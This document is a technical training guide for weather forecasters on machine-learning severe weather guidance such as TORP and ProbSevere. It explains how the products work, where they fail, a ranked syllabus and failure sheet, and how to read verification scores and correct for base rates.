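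Differences between groups of people were larger. Operational forecasters, researchers and academics disagreed notably about which factors matter most for a new product's success in operations. Harrison and colleagues concluded that products need explainable behaviour and users need comprehensive training.

Preliminary interview results suggest that forecasters and researchers understand the same terms differently. In *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) asked more than 25 forecasters what those three terms meant to them. The forecasters talked about their own experience with a product, its interface, and whether it would help them communicate with colleagues and with partners such as emergency managers. In the research literature, the terms referred more to performance, technical understanding and development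 methods. The comparison may exaggerate the difference because it sets interviews against published papers, and researchers tend to write more technically than they talk.

Even so, a developer who writes a lesson alone may well spend too long on the method. In an earlier dissertation, *Machine Learning Co-Production in Operational Meteorology*, Harrison (2022) proposed that researchers and forecasters work together throughout a product's development, and tried this with Storm Prediction Center forecasters on two products. The same arrangement would suit the lesson, because the developer knows what the model was built to do and the forecaster knows which parts of the explanation would matter on shift.

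### Inner workings or track record

Forecasters disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. One told Cains and colleagues that forecasters would adopt a model right away if it performed well, without needing to know what was in it. Another wanted to know a model's strengths and limitations, but not necessarily how it was derived. Others thought they had to know how a model was built to understand why it gives a particular answer. One distrusted black boxes until they had been both understood and seen in action.

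The disagreement is partly about timing. The forecaster who distrusted black boxes also said that a model's inner workings matter less once it has earned trust. But a trainer with two hours still has to decide how much of that time to spend on inner workings.

The argument for the track record is that it directly measures what the forecaster cares about. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a testbed experiment that gives this argument some support. In spring 2022, two groups drew one-hour probability maps for tornadoes, hail and wind. Both groups used the Warn-on-Forecast System, but only one also had machine-learning guidance derived from it. Weather Service forecasters with the guidance scored 20 to 25 percent better for hail and wind on a measure that rewards catching events without too many false alarms.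 They also scored better for tornadoes, although there were few tornadoes.

The facilitators had given these forecasters only an overview at the start of each session, so people can evidently benefit from a product without knowing much about how it works. But the participants were making outlooks rather than warnings, and many had probably applied because they liked new tools. Flora and colleagues also suggest that some may have trusted the guidance too much.

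A more basic weakness of a track record is that it averages over past storms. TORP's national figures, for example, would mislead a forecaster in the western states. Breaking the record down by region and storm type helps until there are too few cases in each group, which happens quickly for tornadoes.

If a lightning feed fails during a severe storm, ProbSevere's probability may come out too low, because the model uses lightning data. A forecaster who knows only that ProbSevere verifies well has no reason to doubt that number, but knowing its inputs would provide one, even if nobody has compiled statistics on feed failures.

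This argument supports teaching the inputs but gives little reason to teach the algorithm, since the forecaster in this example would reach the same conclusion if ProbSevere were a neural network. Knowing that the training cases came mostly from summer might help a forecaster judge whether 40 percent is too high for the storm on the screen, but knowing how a decision tree splits its data would not. "Inner workings" covers both kinds of knowledge, and the disagreement looks smaller once they are separated.

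It is less clear whether forecasters need explanations on the screen. In the 2022 experiment, participants could click on a predicted storm track and see five important inputs, each compared with its values in earlier severe storms. Most found these graphics at least somewhat useful. Some said they understood the inputs better, but many barely used the graphics, and others complained of information overload. Everyone who had the graphics also had the guidance, so the experiment cannot show whether the graphics improved forecasts.

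Flora and colleagues cite research outside meteorology which found that studying explanations could hurt performance, and that explanations helped mainly when the system was wrong or the case was unusual. If the same is true for warnings, forecasters should learn to open the explanation when a probability looks odd and leave it closed for most storms.

Knowing a product's inputs can also tempt a forecaster to skip checks. One forecaster expected to work faster with this knowledge by not looking at parameters the product had already taken into account. This is partly right, because if a product already uses wind shear, strong shear on another screen is not independent support for the product's probability. But the forecaster still has to check that the shear value is sound, and skipping that check would be automation bias.

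On balance, the syllabus should cover a model's track record, its inputs, and where its training data came from. The mathematics can be optional reading for the forecasters who enjoy it.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

With 16 forecasters, one changed answer can move an attribute across the 50 percent mark. Even if they had been a random sample of the workforce, 8 out of 16 would be compatible with about 28 to 72 percent of all forecasters. The attributes at the top of the list probably belong there, but their order means little.

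A bigger problem is that both products in the first study forecast up to 36 hours ahead, which leaves time to compare models and explore a web page. A forecaster looking at TORP has minutes, so knowing a failure mode by heart may help more than an interactive display. The last interviews also took place before the Warn-on-Forecast demonstration and two years before the third version of ProbSevere went into service. Forecasters who now see these products every week may have different questions.

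Most importantly, the forecasters reported what they wanted by choosing from a list that researchers had written. Cains and colleagues suggest comparing such answers with what forecasters do in real training and operations. Measuring what forecasters need would require teaching a topic to some of them and not to others, then comparing their decisions.

A training officer can at least update the survey by putting the same 20 items to the office's own staff about ProbSevere or TORP. The research team has published its questionnaire and interview materials as *Interviews with NWS Forecasters related to severe weather*. The officer should also add a few factual questions about the product, because wrong answers are better evidence of a training need than ratings.

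### A ranked syllabus

The topics below are ordered first by how much they would help a forecaster recognise a wrong probability, and then by whether forecasters called them essential. Nobody has tested this order, and an office should change it if its own survey shows different needs. An office with very little time should work down the list until time runs out.

**Before the season**

| Rank | Topic | What the forecaster should be able to do afterwards | Support |
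|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure modes and their causes | Name the situations in which the product tends to go wrong, and say in which direction | Failure modes essential in both settings; causes in training |
| 2 | Inputs and training data | Say what the product cannot see, which regions and seasons it learned from, and that it does not learn between versions | Inputs essential in both settings; training data in training; mistaken beliefs in the interviews |
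| 3 | Track record | Say how often a given probability verifies locally, and whether the product beats the guidance already in use | Essential in both settings; raised trust for 14 of 16 |
| 4 | Past cases, including failures | Decide whether to follow the product before learning the outcome | Essential in training; forecasters asked for repeated experience |
| 5 | The display | Find the probability, its inputs and its history without searching | Interaction and sampling essential in both settings |
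| 6 | The method, in a few sentences | Explain to a colleague roughly how the product turns inputs into a probability | Derivation essential in training; technique apparently below half |

Past cases come fourth only because forecasters will learn more from them once they know what to look for. They may well deserve the most time.

**At the desk**

| Rank | Check | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do radar, satellite and ground reports support the probability? | Observations are the best evidence that the product is wrong about this storm |
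| 2 | Does the storm match a known failure mode? | A short card beside the screen is quicker than memory and can include the local track record |
| 3 | Are the inputs present and plausible? | A missing feed or contaminated radar data can spoil the output |
| 4 | Does similar guidance for the same time agree? | Disagreement is a reason to look closer |
| 5 | How has the probability changed over recent updates? | A steady rise means more than one jump, provided the software is still following the same storm |

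Forecasters have to fit all of this into the few minutes they have for interrogation. The first two checks should become routine for any storm where the probability might affect the decision. The others can be saved for when the probability looks wrong or the decision is close.

The lesson needs a warning about the fourth check. WoFS-PHI takes ProbSevere and TORP as inputs, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation. An error in TORP could also raise the WoFS-PHI probability, and the agreement would make the error more convincing.

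## Teaching how the products work and where they fail

The syllabus ranks failure modes above inputs and method, but a lesson should probably cover inputs and method first. Forecasters who know what the software does with the radar data will remember most failures more easily and recognise them in unfamiliar forms. Fifteen minutes on each product should be enough, which leaves half of a one-hour lesson for the failures.

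### One storm through TORP

The invented May storm described earlier is 30 miles (48 kilometres) from the radar and has 35 knots of rotation. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* describes what the software does with each new scan.

TORP uses the lowest sweep of a single radar, normally with the antenna tilted half a degree above the horizon. Doppler radar can measure wind speeds only up to a limit, and faster winds appear with the wrong speed or even the wrong direction. The software first corrects these errors, a step called dealiasing. It then calculates azimuthal shear, which is how sharply the wind toward or away from the radar changes from one side of the beam to the other. Rotation of 35 knots means a difference of 70 knots, or 36 metres per second, between the two sides of the circulation. If they are 3 kilometres apart, the shear is roughly

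36 m/s ÷ 3,000 m = 0.012 per second

The cut-off is 0.006 per second, so this storm passes easily. TORP groups neighbouring points above the cut-off into one object. It discards groups of fewer than four points as probable noise, along with objects that have too little radar echo around them. By default it also ignores anything more than 160 kilometres away. Passing the cut-off means only that the rotation deserves a closer look. In the developers' data, 92 percent of samples with a tornado in progress passed, but so did 68 percent of samples with severe weather of any kind.

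TORP next gathers the radar data within 2.5 kilometres of the strongest shear and summarises each radar product by values such as its minimum, median and maximum. The products include dual-polarization measurements, which can distinguish flying debris from rain because they depend on the shape and variety of the targets. The developers removed predictors that largely duplicated others and kept 62. Maximum shear is the most important predictor, with an importance score of 0.29, compared with 0.14 for the second and less than 0.05 for any other.

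All 62 inputs to TORP's probability come from the radar. TORP can use a weather model's average wind to follow a storm, but the probability does not include the temperature, moisture or wind profile of the storm's surroundings. When the forecaster in May noted that the surrounding air favoured tornadoes, that was evidence the probability did not already reflect.

The predictors then go through a random forest of 500 decision trees, each of which is a series of comparisons. In the developers' published example, the first comparison tests whether the maximum shear exceeds about 0.0129 per second. The May storm falls just short and takes the "no" branch, where the tree compares another predictor with another threshold. After at most ten comparisons, the storm reaches a leaf, which is a group of training examples that took the same route. The tree outputs the share of those examples that were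 tornadic, which is 40 percent for one leaf in the published example and 96.3 percent for another. TORP averages the outputs of all 500 trees, so if half gave 40 percent and half gave 70, the forecaster would see 55 percent.

TORP scores an object separately in each scan, then links it to its earlier positions to show a trend. The probability can therefore change sharply from one scan to the next. Even a steady rise can mislead, because the same flaw in the radar data can affect several scans in a row.

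### What TORP learned from

The training set has 166,145 points from 2011 to 2016, of which 17,336 (10.4 percent) were tornadic. Because that percentage reflects the developers' choice of examples, it is not the chance that a rotating storm will produce a tornado.

The first version of TORP's random forest was trained only on data from the locations of storm reports, and it gave high probabilities to noisy velocity data. The developers added those false alarms to the training set and retrained it. They also gave the rarer tornadic examples extra weight, which tends to raise the probabilities. TORP's probabilities match observed frequencies only above about 55 percent.

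TORP estimates whether a tornado is happening now, because an example counted as tornadic only if a tornado was in progress at about that time. The developers found that two of the five highest-scoring false alarms in one group of test storms came 3 to 10 minutes before a tornado. Forecasters would have welcomed these early signals but shouldn't count on them. In posts on NSSL's testbed blog, one forecaster wrote that TORP gave almost no lead time for tornadoes in squall lines, especially with the display set to hide probabilities below 40 or 50 percent.

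ProbSevere's tornado probability covers the whole storm over the next hour. If TORP gives 55 percent and ProbSevere gives 20 percent for the same storm, the two values can be consistent because they measure the probability of different things. A lesson should include an example like this, since forecasters will often see both side by side.

### ProbSevere in its current version

ProbSevere, which updates every two minutes, starts by outlining each storm in radar and satellite images, whether or not the storm rotates. Within each outline it collects the predictors that NOAA (2025) lists for the version 3 data files. Radar predictors are usually the highest value anywhere in the storm, such as the largest estimated hail size. Predictors for the surrounding air are usually medians from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a weather model that the government runs every hour.

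Four separate models of boosted trees produce the four next-hour probabilities. In each model, the trees' corrections add up to a score *z*, which the software converts into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of zero means 50 percent, and negative scores mean less.

The four models use some different predictors. In the 2022 talk by Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff, the hail model used the density of lightning flashes, while the tornado model used lightning only indirectly, through a separate satellite-based estimate of storm intensity. A failure of the ground-based lightning network should therefore affect the hail probability more than the tornado probability. The current version went into service three years after the talk, so a trainer should confirm its predictors with the developers.

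The developers trained and tested the models on data from 2018 to 2023. *ProbSevere version 3* (2024) reports better performance than version 2 in all seasons and most of the country, although the tornado model improved only modestly. Version 3 also gives lower probabilities. According to the 2022 talk, the most skilful cut-off for any severe weather fell from 60–80 percent to 40–60 percent, and for tornadoes it was only 30–40 percent. Forecasters who learned the product on version 2 may therefore wait for a probability that version 3 rarely reaches.

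### Missing and biased storm reports

Developers mostly use reports from the public, spotters and damage surveys to determine which past storms produced severe weather. In *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020), an early draft of their work on the Warn-on-Forecast System, Flora, Potvin and colleagues call these reports error-prone but the best available. The TORP developers cite an estimate that 45 percent of tornadoes in one study area went unreported because so few people lived there.

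If 60 of every 100 storms with a certain radar signature produce a tornado, but people report only 55 percent of those tornadoes, the training data will show 33 tornadic storms per 100. The model will then learn to give storms with that signature a 33 percent chance of producing a tornado. The underestimate is probably smaller for strong tornadoes, which are harder to miss.

Forecasters can't see this error on the screen, because the number looks like any other. At night or in sparsely populated areas, they should give little weight to a lack of reports when deciding whether a high probability is wrong. A better check is to look for debris in the dual-polarization data. The Weather Service's core radar course teaches forecasters to find the rotation, then look for an overlapping area of low correlation coefficient (a sign of mixed, irregular targets) with reflectivity above 35 dBZ and differential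 reflectivity near zero. A debris signature strongly suggests a tornado, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against a tornado, because weak tornadoes produce these signatures less often.

### Distance and bad velocity data

A radar beam rises and widens with distance. Its height *h* above the radar at distance *r*, for an antenna tilted by an angle *θ*, is approximately

h = r sin θ + r² / (2 × 8,500 km)

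In this formula, 8,500 kilometres is the earth's radius, increased to account for how the air usually bends the beam. The beam's height at the May storm is about half a kilometre. At 160 kilometres from the radar, a beam one degree wide is nearly 3 kilometres high and almost 3 kilometres across, so it passes over rotation near the ground and averages out small circulations aloft. Fewer than 2 percent of TORP's training points were more than 160 kilometres from the radar, so the forest also had few distant examples to learn from. False alarms become much more frequent beyond about 140 kilometres. The forecaster should read the storm's distance off the display and use a closer radar if one covers it.

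TORP also has trouble very close to the radar. Within 30 kilometres, it hides any object with a probability below 30 percent to reduce noise. One testbed forecaster saw a clear pair of inbound and outbound winds beside a radar but found no TORP object there, even after turning the filter off. As the circulation moved away, the probability jumped from 25 to 80 percent, and the circulation did produce a tornado. Near the radar, the velocity data are a better guide than the absence of a TORP object.

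The TORP developers describe false alarms from bad velocity data as one of its biggest weaknesses. Some come from dealiasing errors. Others occur when side lobes hit intense hail higher up and the radar records the hail's motion as if it were near the ground. During a storm in Ralls County, Missouri, TORP's probability quickly jumped above 90 percent, and TORP kept an object there for several scans, until the side-lobe contamination disappeared and the probability collapsed. A very high probability without a believable build-up is the warning sign. The forecaster should check whether the low-level echo is weak beneath an intense core, whether the velocities are noisy, and whether the rotation continues at higher tilts.

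TORP can err along squall lines even when the velocities are accurate. Where the line's wind shift runs along the beam, the wind changes sharply from one beam to the next, which gives high shear without a circulation. A forecaster will see a long strip of shear instead of a compact spot. In one case, TORP marked two objects with probabilities above 40 percent along a line where the velocity data showed little cause for concern. In another, a forecaster found an object over a section of Interstate 85 and suspected that the radar had detected traffic, but could not confirm it.

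The blog posts are good teaching examples but poor evidence of how often these errors happen, because forecasters tend to write about surprises. Some posts also describe expected failures that didn't occur. For example, one forecaster expected a partly blocked beam to produce a false object, but none appeared.

### Storms merged, split or lost

ProbSevere has to separate one storm from the next, and sometimes there is no good way to do this because storms merge and split. Ritvanen (2025) notes that poor data can also split or merge the tracks, and that researchers often leave such cases out of their analyses.

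ProbSevere adds up the flashes within an outline to get the storm's flash rate. If it joins a storm with 20 flashes per minute to one with 25, the rate becomes 45 without any change in either storm, and the lightning-jump value can rise with it. Because the radar predictors are maxima, the new object may also combine the hail of one storm with the rotation of the other, so the model scores a storm that doesn't exist. When ProbSevere splits one storm into two objects, the flash rate and lightning-jump value can fall, and the storm's hail and rotation can end up in separate objects.

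The forecaster can see this happen because the outline suddenly changes size or shape along with the probability. A forecaster posting as Tempest Sooner found ProbSevere increasingly hard to use over a large storm system in Indiana, where the objects kept changing in size and number. *ProbSevere Split It* (NSSL, 2019) describes an earlier version that took 15 to 20 minutes to separate two storms.

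To check, the forecaster can replay the last few outlines and then look at a field that doesn't depend on them. In a CIMSS case from 2025, the flash rate of a tornadic storm rose when ProbSevere merged it with a neighbouring storm, which made the rise look artificial. But the flash density measured by satellite, which the outlines don't affect, had started rising about ten minutes earlier. The storm was strengthening, and a forecaster who dismissed the whole trend because of the merger would have been wrong.

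TORP follows small areas of rotation, so a squall line can have several TORP objects where ProbSevere has one large outline. TORP also merges nearby detections, which can hide a second circulation in the same storm. TORP objects in squall lines tend to be brief, but a short trend doesn't mean the rotation is harmless.

### Missing inputs

TORP keeps running as long as it has at least three-quarters of its predictors. It replaces each missing value with the average from the training set, where nine out of ten examples were not tornadic. If the dual-polarization data are lost while a tornado is throwing debris into the air, the substituted averages will probably make the storm look more ordinary and lower TORP's tornado probability.

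Forecasters cannot tell this from the number alone. They have to notice that a radar product is blank or out of date, and should then rely more on the rotation visible in the velocity data.

In NOAA's example of the ProbSevere display, hovering over a storm opens a box with lightning flash rates from both a ground-based network and a satellite. If one rate is zero and the other is high, the forecaster should suspect a missing feed. A modest disagreement is normal because the two instruments detect lightning differently.

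The box also includes values from the HRRR, such as the energy available to the storm and the change of wind with height. These values may be wrong, for instance because the model has failed to cool the air behind an earlier storm. Forecasters can compare the box with a nearby weather station in a few seconds, which is most useful when the probability disagrees with the radar.

### Unfamiliar places, seasons and source models

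A model can fail on a storm that looks normal on the screen if its training data included few storms like it. Only 186 of TORP's 10,777 training points from the western United States were tornadic. Many western tornadoes are also weak or form under ordinary storms without a rotating updraft. At a 50 percent cut-off, TORP detected 17 percent of the region's tornadic cases, and 85 percent of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

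The developers suggest a lower cut-off in the West. At 40 percent, TORP detected 27 percent of the cases, and false alarms rose to 88 percent of detections. Neither setting is much use for deciding on a warning. Western forecasters may get more from the radar values and trends that TORP collects for each rotation than from its probability.

The season of the training cases also matters. Flora and colleagues trained their 2026 models on warm-season cases, mostly from the central Great Plains. A forecaster in Georgia in January needs a note of where and when the training cases occurred to check whether they resemble the situation at hand.

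Some machine-learning models are trained on a weather model's output and learn its systematic errors. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards*, point out that developers must refit such a model when the configuration of the underlying weather model changes. Until they do, the probabilities may be too high or too low for every storm. Forecasters should suspect this problem if the errors begin on the date of an upgrade. One storm isn't enough to show it, so the office needs to compare a few weeks of forecasts with what happened.

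### Rare extremes

Learned models have difficulty going beyond the relationships in their training data, as McCloskey notes in a student paper on severe weather guidance. For example, if the highest shear threshold in a decision tree is 0.02 per second, storms with shear of 0.021 and 0.05 per second take the same branch, so the second storm's stronger shear can't raise the probability the tree gives it.

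In the 2026 study by Flora and colleagues, the tree-based model never gave a probability above 60 percent, while a neural network trained for the same task went up to 100. The tree-based model still had the best overall scores, so a low maximum is a problem only if a forecaster expects the most dangerous storms to approach 100 percent. The current ProbSevere tornado model rarely reached 60 percent in the developers' tests. Five minutes before the warning, it gave the storm that produced the Winterset, Iowa, tornado a probability of 22 percent, compared with 9 percent from the old version.

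Extreme values can also cause false alarms. Three of the five highest-scoring TORP errors mentioned earlier involved strong supercells with extreme rotation and no tornado. Bad dealiasing may have contributed, but the developers think radar data alone may not always separate such storms from tornadic ones. The forecaster should check where the probability falls in the product's usual range, then look for evidence the model doesn't use. For TORP, this evidence is the conditions in the surrounding air and reports from the ground.

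### Why learned rain nowcasts blur

Precipitation nowcasts have their own flaw, which would remain even with perfect data. Developers often train the neural network to minimise the average squared difference between its forecast and the observed rain, and the network does this best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose that a storm is equally likely to drop 60 millimetres of rain per hour on the east valley or the west valley, and the other valley will stay dry. If the network forecasts an amount *f* for each valley, the expected squared error is

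E(f) = ½(60 − f)² + ½f²

This is lowest when *f* is 30.

| Forecast | East valley | West valley | Expected squared error per valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 30 mm per hour | 30 mm per hour | 900 |
| Sharp, storm in the east | 60 mm per hour | 0 | 1,800 |

The sharp forecast has no error half the time and an error of 3,600 in each valley the other half. Model training therefore favours the blurred forecast, even though it is certain to be wrong in both valleys. If flash flooding begins at 40 millimetres per hour, the blurred forecast shows no flood in either valley, although one will flood.

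With ten equally likely locations instead of two, the forecast would be 6 millimetres per hour in each. The number of possible locations grows with lead time, so the forecast rain spreads out and weakens. Training on the absolute error instead of the squared error doesn't solve the problem. The best forecast is then the median, which is zero wherever the chance of rain is below half, so the storm can vanish.

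A forecaster can recognise blurring by comparing the peak rain rate at the start of the nowcast with the peak an hour later. If the peak falls steadily while the real storm has held its strength on radar, the model's training is a more likely cause than the weather. The forecaster can also compare the rain now falling with what the nowcast from an hour ago predicted. Until the two match closely, the nowcast is better for judging where the rain is heading than for deciding whether it will exceed a flood threshold.

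If nobody can tell which of two valleys a storm will hit, a forecast of 50 percent in both is correct, but a forecast of 30 millimetres in both is misleading. Forecasters therefore need to check whether the legend shows probabilities or amounts before deciding whether a map's smoothness is a fault. Flora and colleagues found in 2026 that their neural network gave smoother probability maps than the trees, as in earlier studies. Probability maps can still be too smooth, and in their 2021 study Flora and colleagues stopped relying on a purely grid-based method because its output was too smooth for forecasts of individual storms.

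### What generative nowcasts change

Each run of a generative nowcast produces one realistic rainfall pattern instead of an average of the possible patterns. Developers may train it against a second network that tries to tell its forecasts from real radar images, or train it to turn random noise into a realistic image step by step. Running it again gives a different pattern. In the example, about five of ten runs should put 60 millimetres in the east valley, and the rest should put it in the west valley. Rainfall now reaches the flood threshold in every run, and counting the runs gives a rough probability for each valley.

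But a forecaster who sees only one run sees a detailed storm that may be in the wrong valley. The detail doesn't show that the location is right, because the training rewards realism wherever the storm ends up. A single run in this example has an expected squared error of 1,800, twice that of the blurred forecast, so anyone who judges it by that score alone would miss its advantage.

A small number of runs can also miss something important. If a flood has a 20 percent chance of happening, the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The runs may also be too similar, which makes the forecast look more certain than it is. A model that can generate a convincing new storm may generate one where none will form. Averaging the runs doesn't solve these problems, because it blurs the forecast again.

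Sharper images don't solve the problem of predicting how storms develop. Ritvanen wrote in 2025 that this remains a challenge, although researchers have studied the prediction of storm locations extensively. A trainer should ask the supplier what the developers trained the nowcast to minimise and whether the display shows one run, several or an average. In class, forecasters should see several runs from the same starting time beside the rain that fell.

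### What explanation displays can show

Several products now include some information about how they produced a number. The simplest form is the hover box, which lists the input values. TORP also labels some of these values, from "low" to "extreme", based on past storms. ProbSevere's developers have also charted each input's contribution to one storm's probability, though forecasters don't necessarily see these charts on shift.

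CIMSS's *The impact of satellite inputs in ProbSevere v3* explains that the bars in those charts show log-odds, the same scale as the score *z* above. Inputs with bars to the right raise the probability, and those with bars to the left lower it. An input with a bar of 1.5 would raise one storm's probability from 5 percent to 19 percent, but another's from 50 percent to 82 percent. Forecasters can safely use the bars to rank the inputs for one storm, but they shouldn't read them as percentages because the same bar can represent different changes in probability.

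Cintineo and Lindstrom argue that the hover box makes the model less of a black box by helping forecasters understand why the probability changes. This seems right for some failures. In the November case from the first section, seeing that scarce lightning was holding the probability down would have helped a forecaster who already knew about ProbSevere's weakness with low-lightning storms.

Bad data are harder to catch with an explanation chart. In Ralls County, a chart would probably have shown strong shear as the main reason for the 90 percent, just as it would have for a real tornado. An explanation starts from the input values and can't show whether they are correct. It does show which input most needs checking, so training should teach forecasters to find the top input and check it in the original radar, satellite or lightning data.

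Explanations also omit any information the model doesn't use, such as a gust that an airport has just measured. They look normal even for a storm in a region where the model works poorly. After storms merge, the box shows a higher flash rate but not that the outline grew. If two inputs carry much the same information, a chart may divide the importance between them almost arbitrarily, and neither bar will show how much the model depends on the pair.

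There is little evidence that displays help forecasters catch errors. In *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment*, Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues (2023) had 18 forecasters try TORP and its hover box over three weeks. The forecasters said the new tools increased their confidence and their awareness of the storms around them, but more confidence would be harmful on a storm with side-lobe contamination. The researchers designed the experiment to collect feedback, had no comparison group without the tools, and chose participants mainly for their statements about why they wanted to take part.

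TORP's hover box addresses a problem with the older mesocyclone detection algorithm. In a 2019 experiment, most forecasters said they didn't use that algorithm, partly because its large fixed table got in the way. They suggested a small icon with details on demand, which TORP now has. But trainers shouldn't assume that forecasters will open the box, since many in the 2022 Warn-on-Forecast experiment barely used their explanation graphics.

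### A failure sheet for TORP

The one-page template below is for a card kept beside the screen. An office should remove rows that don't apply locally, fill in the blanks and have a forecaster try the card on a past storm before anyone uses it on shift.

**TORP: when to doubt the number**

Software version: ____  Sheet last checked: ____

**Meaning:** the estimated chance that this rotation has a tornado now. It is not a forecast for the next hour.

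**Data used:** the lowest sweep of one radar. TORP does not use the surrounding air, lightning, satellite images or ground reports.

**Training:** 2011–2016, mostly central and eastern states.

| What you see | Likely cause | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump to a very high value | Side lobes or failed dealiasing | Too high | Noisy velocities? Weak echo under an intense core? Rotation at higher tilts? |
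| Object on a long strip of shear in a squall line | Wind shift runs along the beam | Too high | Is there a compact pair of inbound and outbound winds? |
| Object that stays over a road or wind farm | Radar echo from the ground | Too high | Does it move with the storm? |
| Rotation within 30 km but no object | Noise filter or poor detection near the radar | Too low | Use the velocity data and another radar |
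| Storm beyond 140 km | High, wide beam | Either way | Use a closer radar |
| Brief rotation in a squall line | Tornado may form and end within a few scans | Too low or too late | Don't wait for a trend if other evidence supports a warning |
| Blank or old dual-polarization data | TORP fills gaps with average values | Often too low | Give the velocity data more weight |
| Storm in the western states | Few tornadoes in the training data | Either way | Use the radar values and trend, not the probability alone |

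**Local record at 50 percent or higher:** ____ detections, of which ____ had a tornado.

**At night or in empty country:** a lack of reports does not mean that TORP is wrong. Look for debris.

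## Teaching forecasters to read verification

The failure sheet leaves a blank for how many local TORP detections reached 50 percent and how many of those had a tornado. Filling it in is a small exercise in verification. Verification results raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters in the interviews described earlier, so a forecaster who misreads a verification slide may well end up trusting a product for a bad reason.

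Forecasters should know how often a stated probability has come true, and for which storms, even though they don't have time to calculate scores on shift. They should notice when those storms differ from the ones they are watching, and know roughly what the probability means for a warning. Working through one small verification table by hand before the season is a good start.

### Scores from ten storms

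The ten storms below are invented. The fourth column treats any probability of 50 percent or more as a prediction of a tornado.

| Storm | Stated probability | Tornado? | Result at a 50 percent cut-off | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | Hit | 0.01 |
| B | 80% | Yes | Hit | 0.04 |
| C | 70% | No | False alarm | 0.49 |
| D | 60% | Yes | Hit | 0.16 |
| E | 50% | No | False alarm | 0.25 |
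| F | 40% | Yes | Miss | 0.36 |
| G | 30% | No | Correct negative | 0.09 |
| H | 20% | No | Correct negative | 0.04 |
| I | 10% | No | Correct negative | 0.01 |
| J | 10% | No | Correct negative | 0.01 |

The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that the product caught:

POD = hits / (hits + misses) = 3 / 4 = 75 percent

The false alarm ratio is the share of its tornado predictions that were wrong:

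FAR = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 2 / 5 = 40 percent

People often confuse this with the probability of false detection, which is the share of non-tornadic storms that the product flagged (here 2 out of 6, or 33 percent). The two can differ greatly when tornadoes are rare.

The critical success index combines misses and false alarms in one number and leaves out the correct negatives:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 3 / 6 = 0.50

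These scores all depend on the cut-off, but the Brier score doesn't, because it uses the probabilities themselves. The last column shows the squared difference between each storm's stated probability and its outcome (1 for a tornado, 0 for none). The Brier score is the average of that column, 1.46 / 10 = 0.146, and a perfect product would score 0. The score means little without a comparison. Giving every storm the base rate of 40 percent would score 0.24, so the product's score is 39 percent lower.

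A reliability diagram shows whether events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. The developer groups forecasts with similar probabilities, then plots each group's average probability against the share of its storms that had a tornado. Points on the diagonal are reliable, and points below it show probabilities that are too high. Ten storms are too few for a diagram, because most groups would hold one storm and could only plot at 0 or 100 percent. Many published diagrams have a milder form of this problem at the right-hand end, where high probabilities are scarce. Forecasters should therefore check the number of cases in each group before reading the curve. The choice of groups also affects the diagram. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) cites earlier work in which small changes to the groups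 produced drastically different diagrams.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Suppose a software error halves every probability in the table, so that storm A gets 45 percent and storm B gets 40 percent. The average stated probability falls to 23 percent, although 40 percent of the storms had a tornado, and the Brier score worsens to about 0.20. No storm reaches the old cut-off of 50 percent, so the product misses every tornado.

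But the order of the storms hasn't changed. Pairing each of the four tornadic storms with each of the six others makes 24 pairs. In 21 of them, or 88 percent, the tornadic storm has the higher probability, both before and after the error. This ability to rank events above non-events is called discrimination. A forecaster who knew about the error could lower the cut-off to 25 percent and get the same hits, misses and false alarms as before.

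The share of correctly ordered pairs equals the area under the ROC curve, a score that developers often quote. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect ranking. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* reports 0.89 for TORP, a good score, but TORP's probabilities are reliable only above about 55 percent. TORP's developers advise treating values below 20 percent as non-tornadic most of the time. So TORP is better at showing which rotation to examine first than at giving the chance of a tornado, at least in the lower half of its range, and forecasters can't learn this from a slide that shows only the area under the curve.

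### The base-rate problem

A score that is reliable in the developer's data can be far too high for the storms a forecaster examines if tornadoes are rarer among them. Suppose a score was reliable in a training sample in which 10.4 percent of cases were tornadic, the same share as in TORP's training data, but only 1 percent of the storms a forecaster examines produce a tornado. The 1 percent is an assumption for this exercise, and an office should replace it with its own figure.

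Counts are the easiest way to see what a stated 50 percent means for this forecaster. Of 10,000 training cases, 1,040 were tornadic and 8,960 were not. If a score of 50 percent was reliable, it was given to equal numbers of tornadic and non-tornadic cases. If that number was 260, the score was given to a quarter of the tornadic cases and 2.9 percent of the others.

Of 10,000 storms that a forecaster sees, 100 are tornadic. If the model scores each kind of storm as it did in training, it gives a score of 50 percent to a quarter of the tornadic storms (25) and 2.9 percent of the other 9,900 (287). A tornado therefore occurs in 25 of these 312 storms, or about 8 percent.

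The shortcut uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. Multiply the stated odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

corrected odds = stated odds × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.104 / 0.896) = stated odds × 0.087

For a stated 50 percent, the odds are 1, so the corrected odds are 0.087 and the corrected probability is 0.087 / 1.087, again about 8 percent.

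| Stated probability | Corrected for an assumed 1 percent base rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 95% | 62% |

The ranking still holds, so a storm at 80 percent deserves attention before one at 50 percent. A probability of 8 percent is eight times the assumed base rate, which is enough to justify examining a storm closely, but not issuing a warning without that examination.

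### When the correction fails

The calculation assumes that tornadoes have become rarer and nothing else has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and separates it from cases where the link between the predictors and the event has also changed, which are generally harder to adapt to. The western states, where many tornadoes come from non-rotating storms, are an example of the harder kind, so multiplying the odds would fix only part of the problem there.

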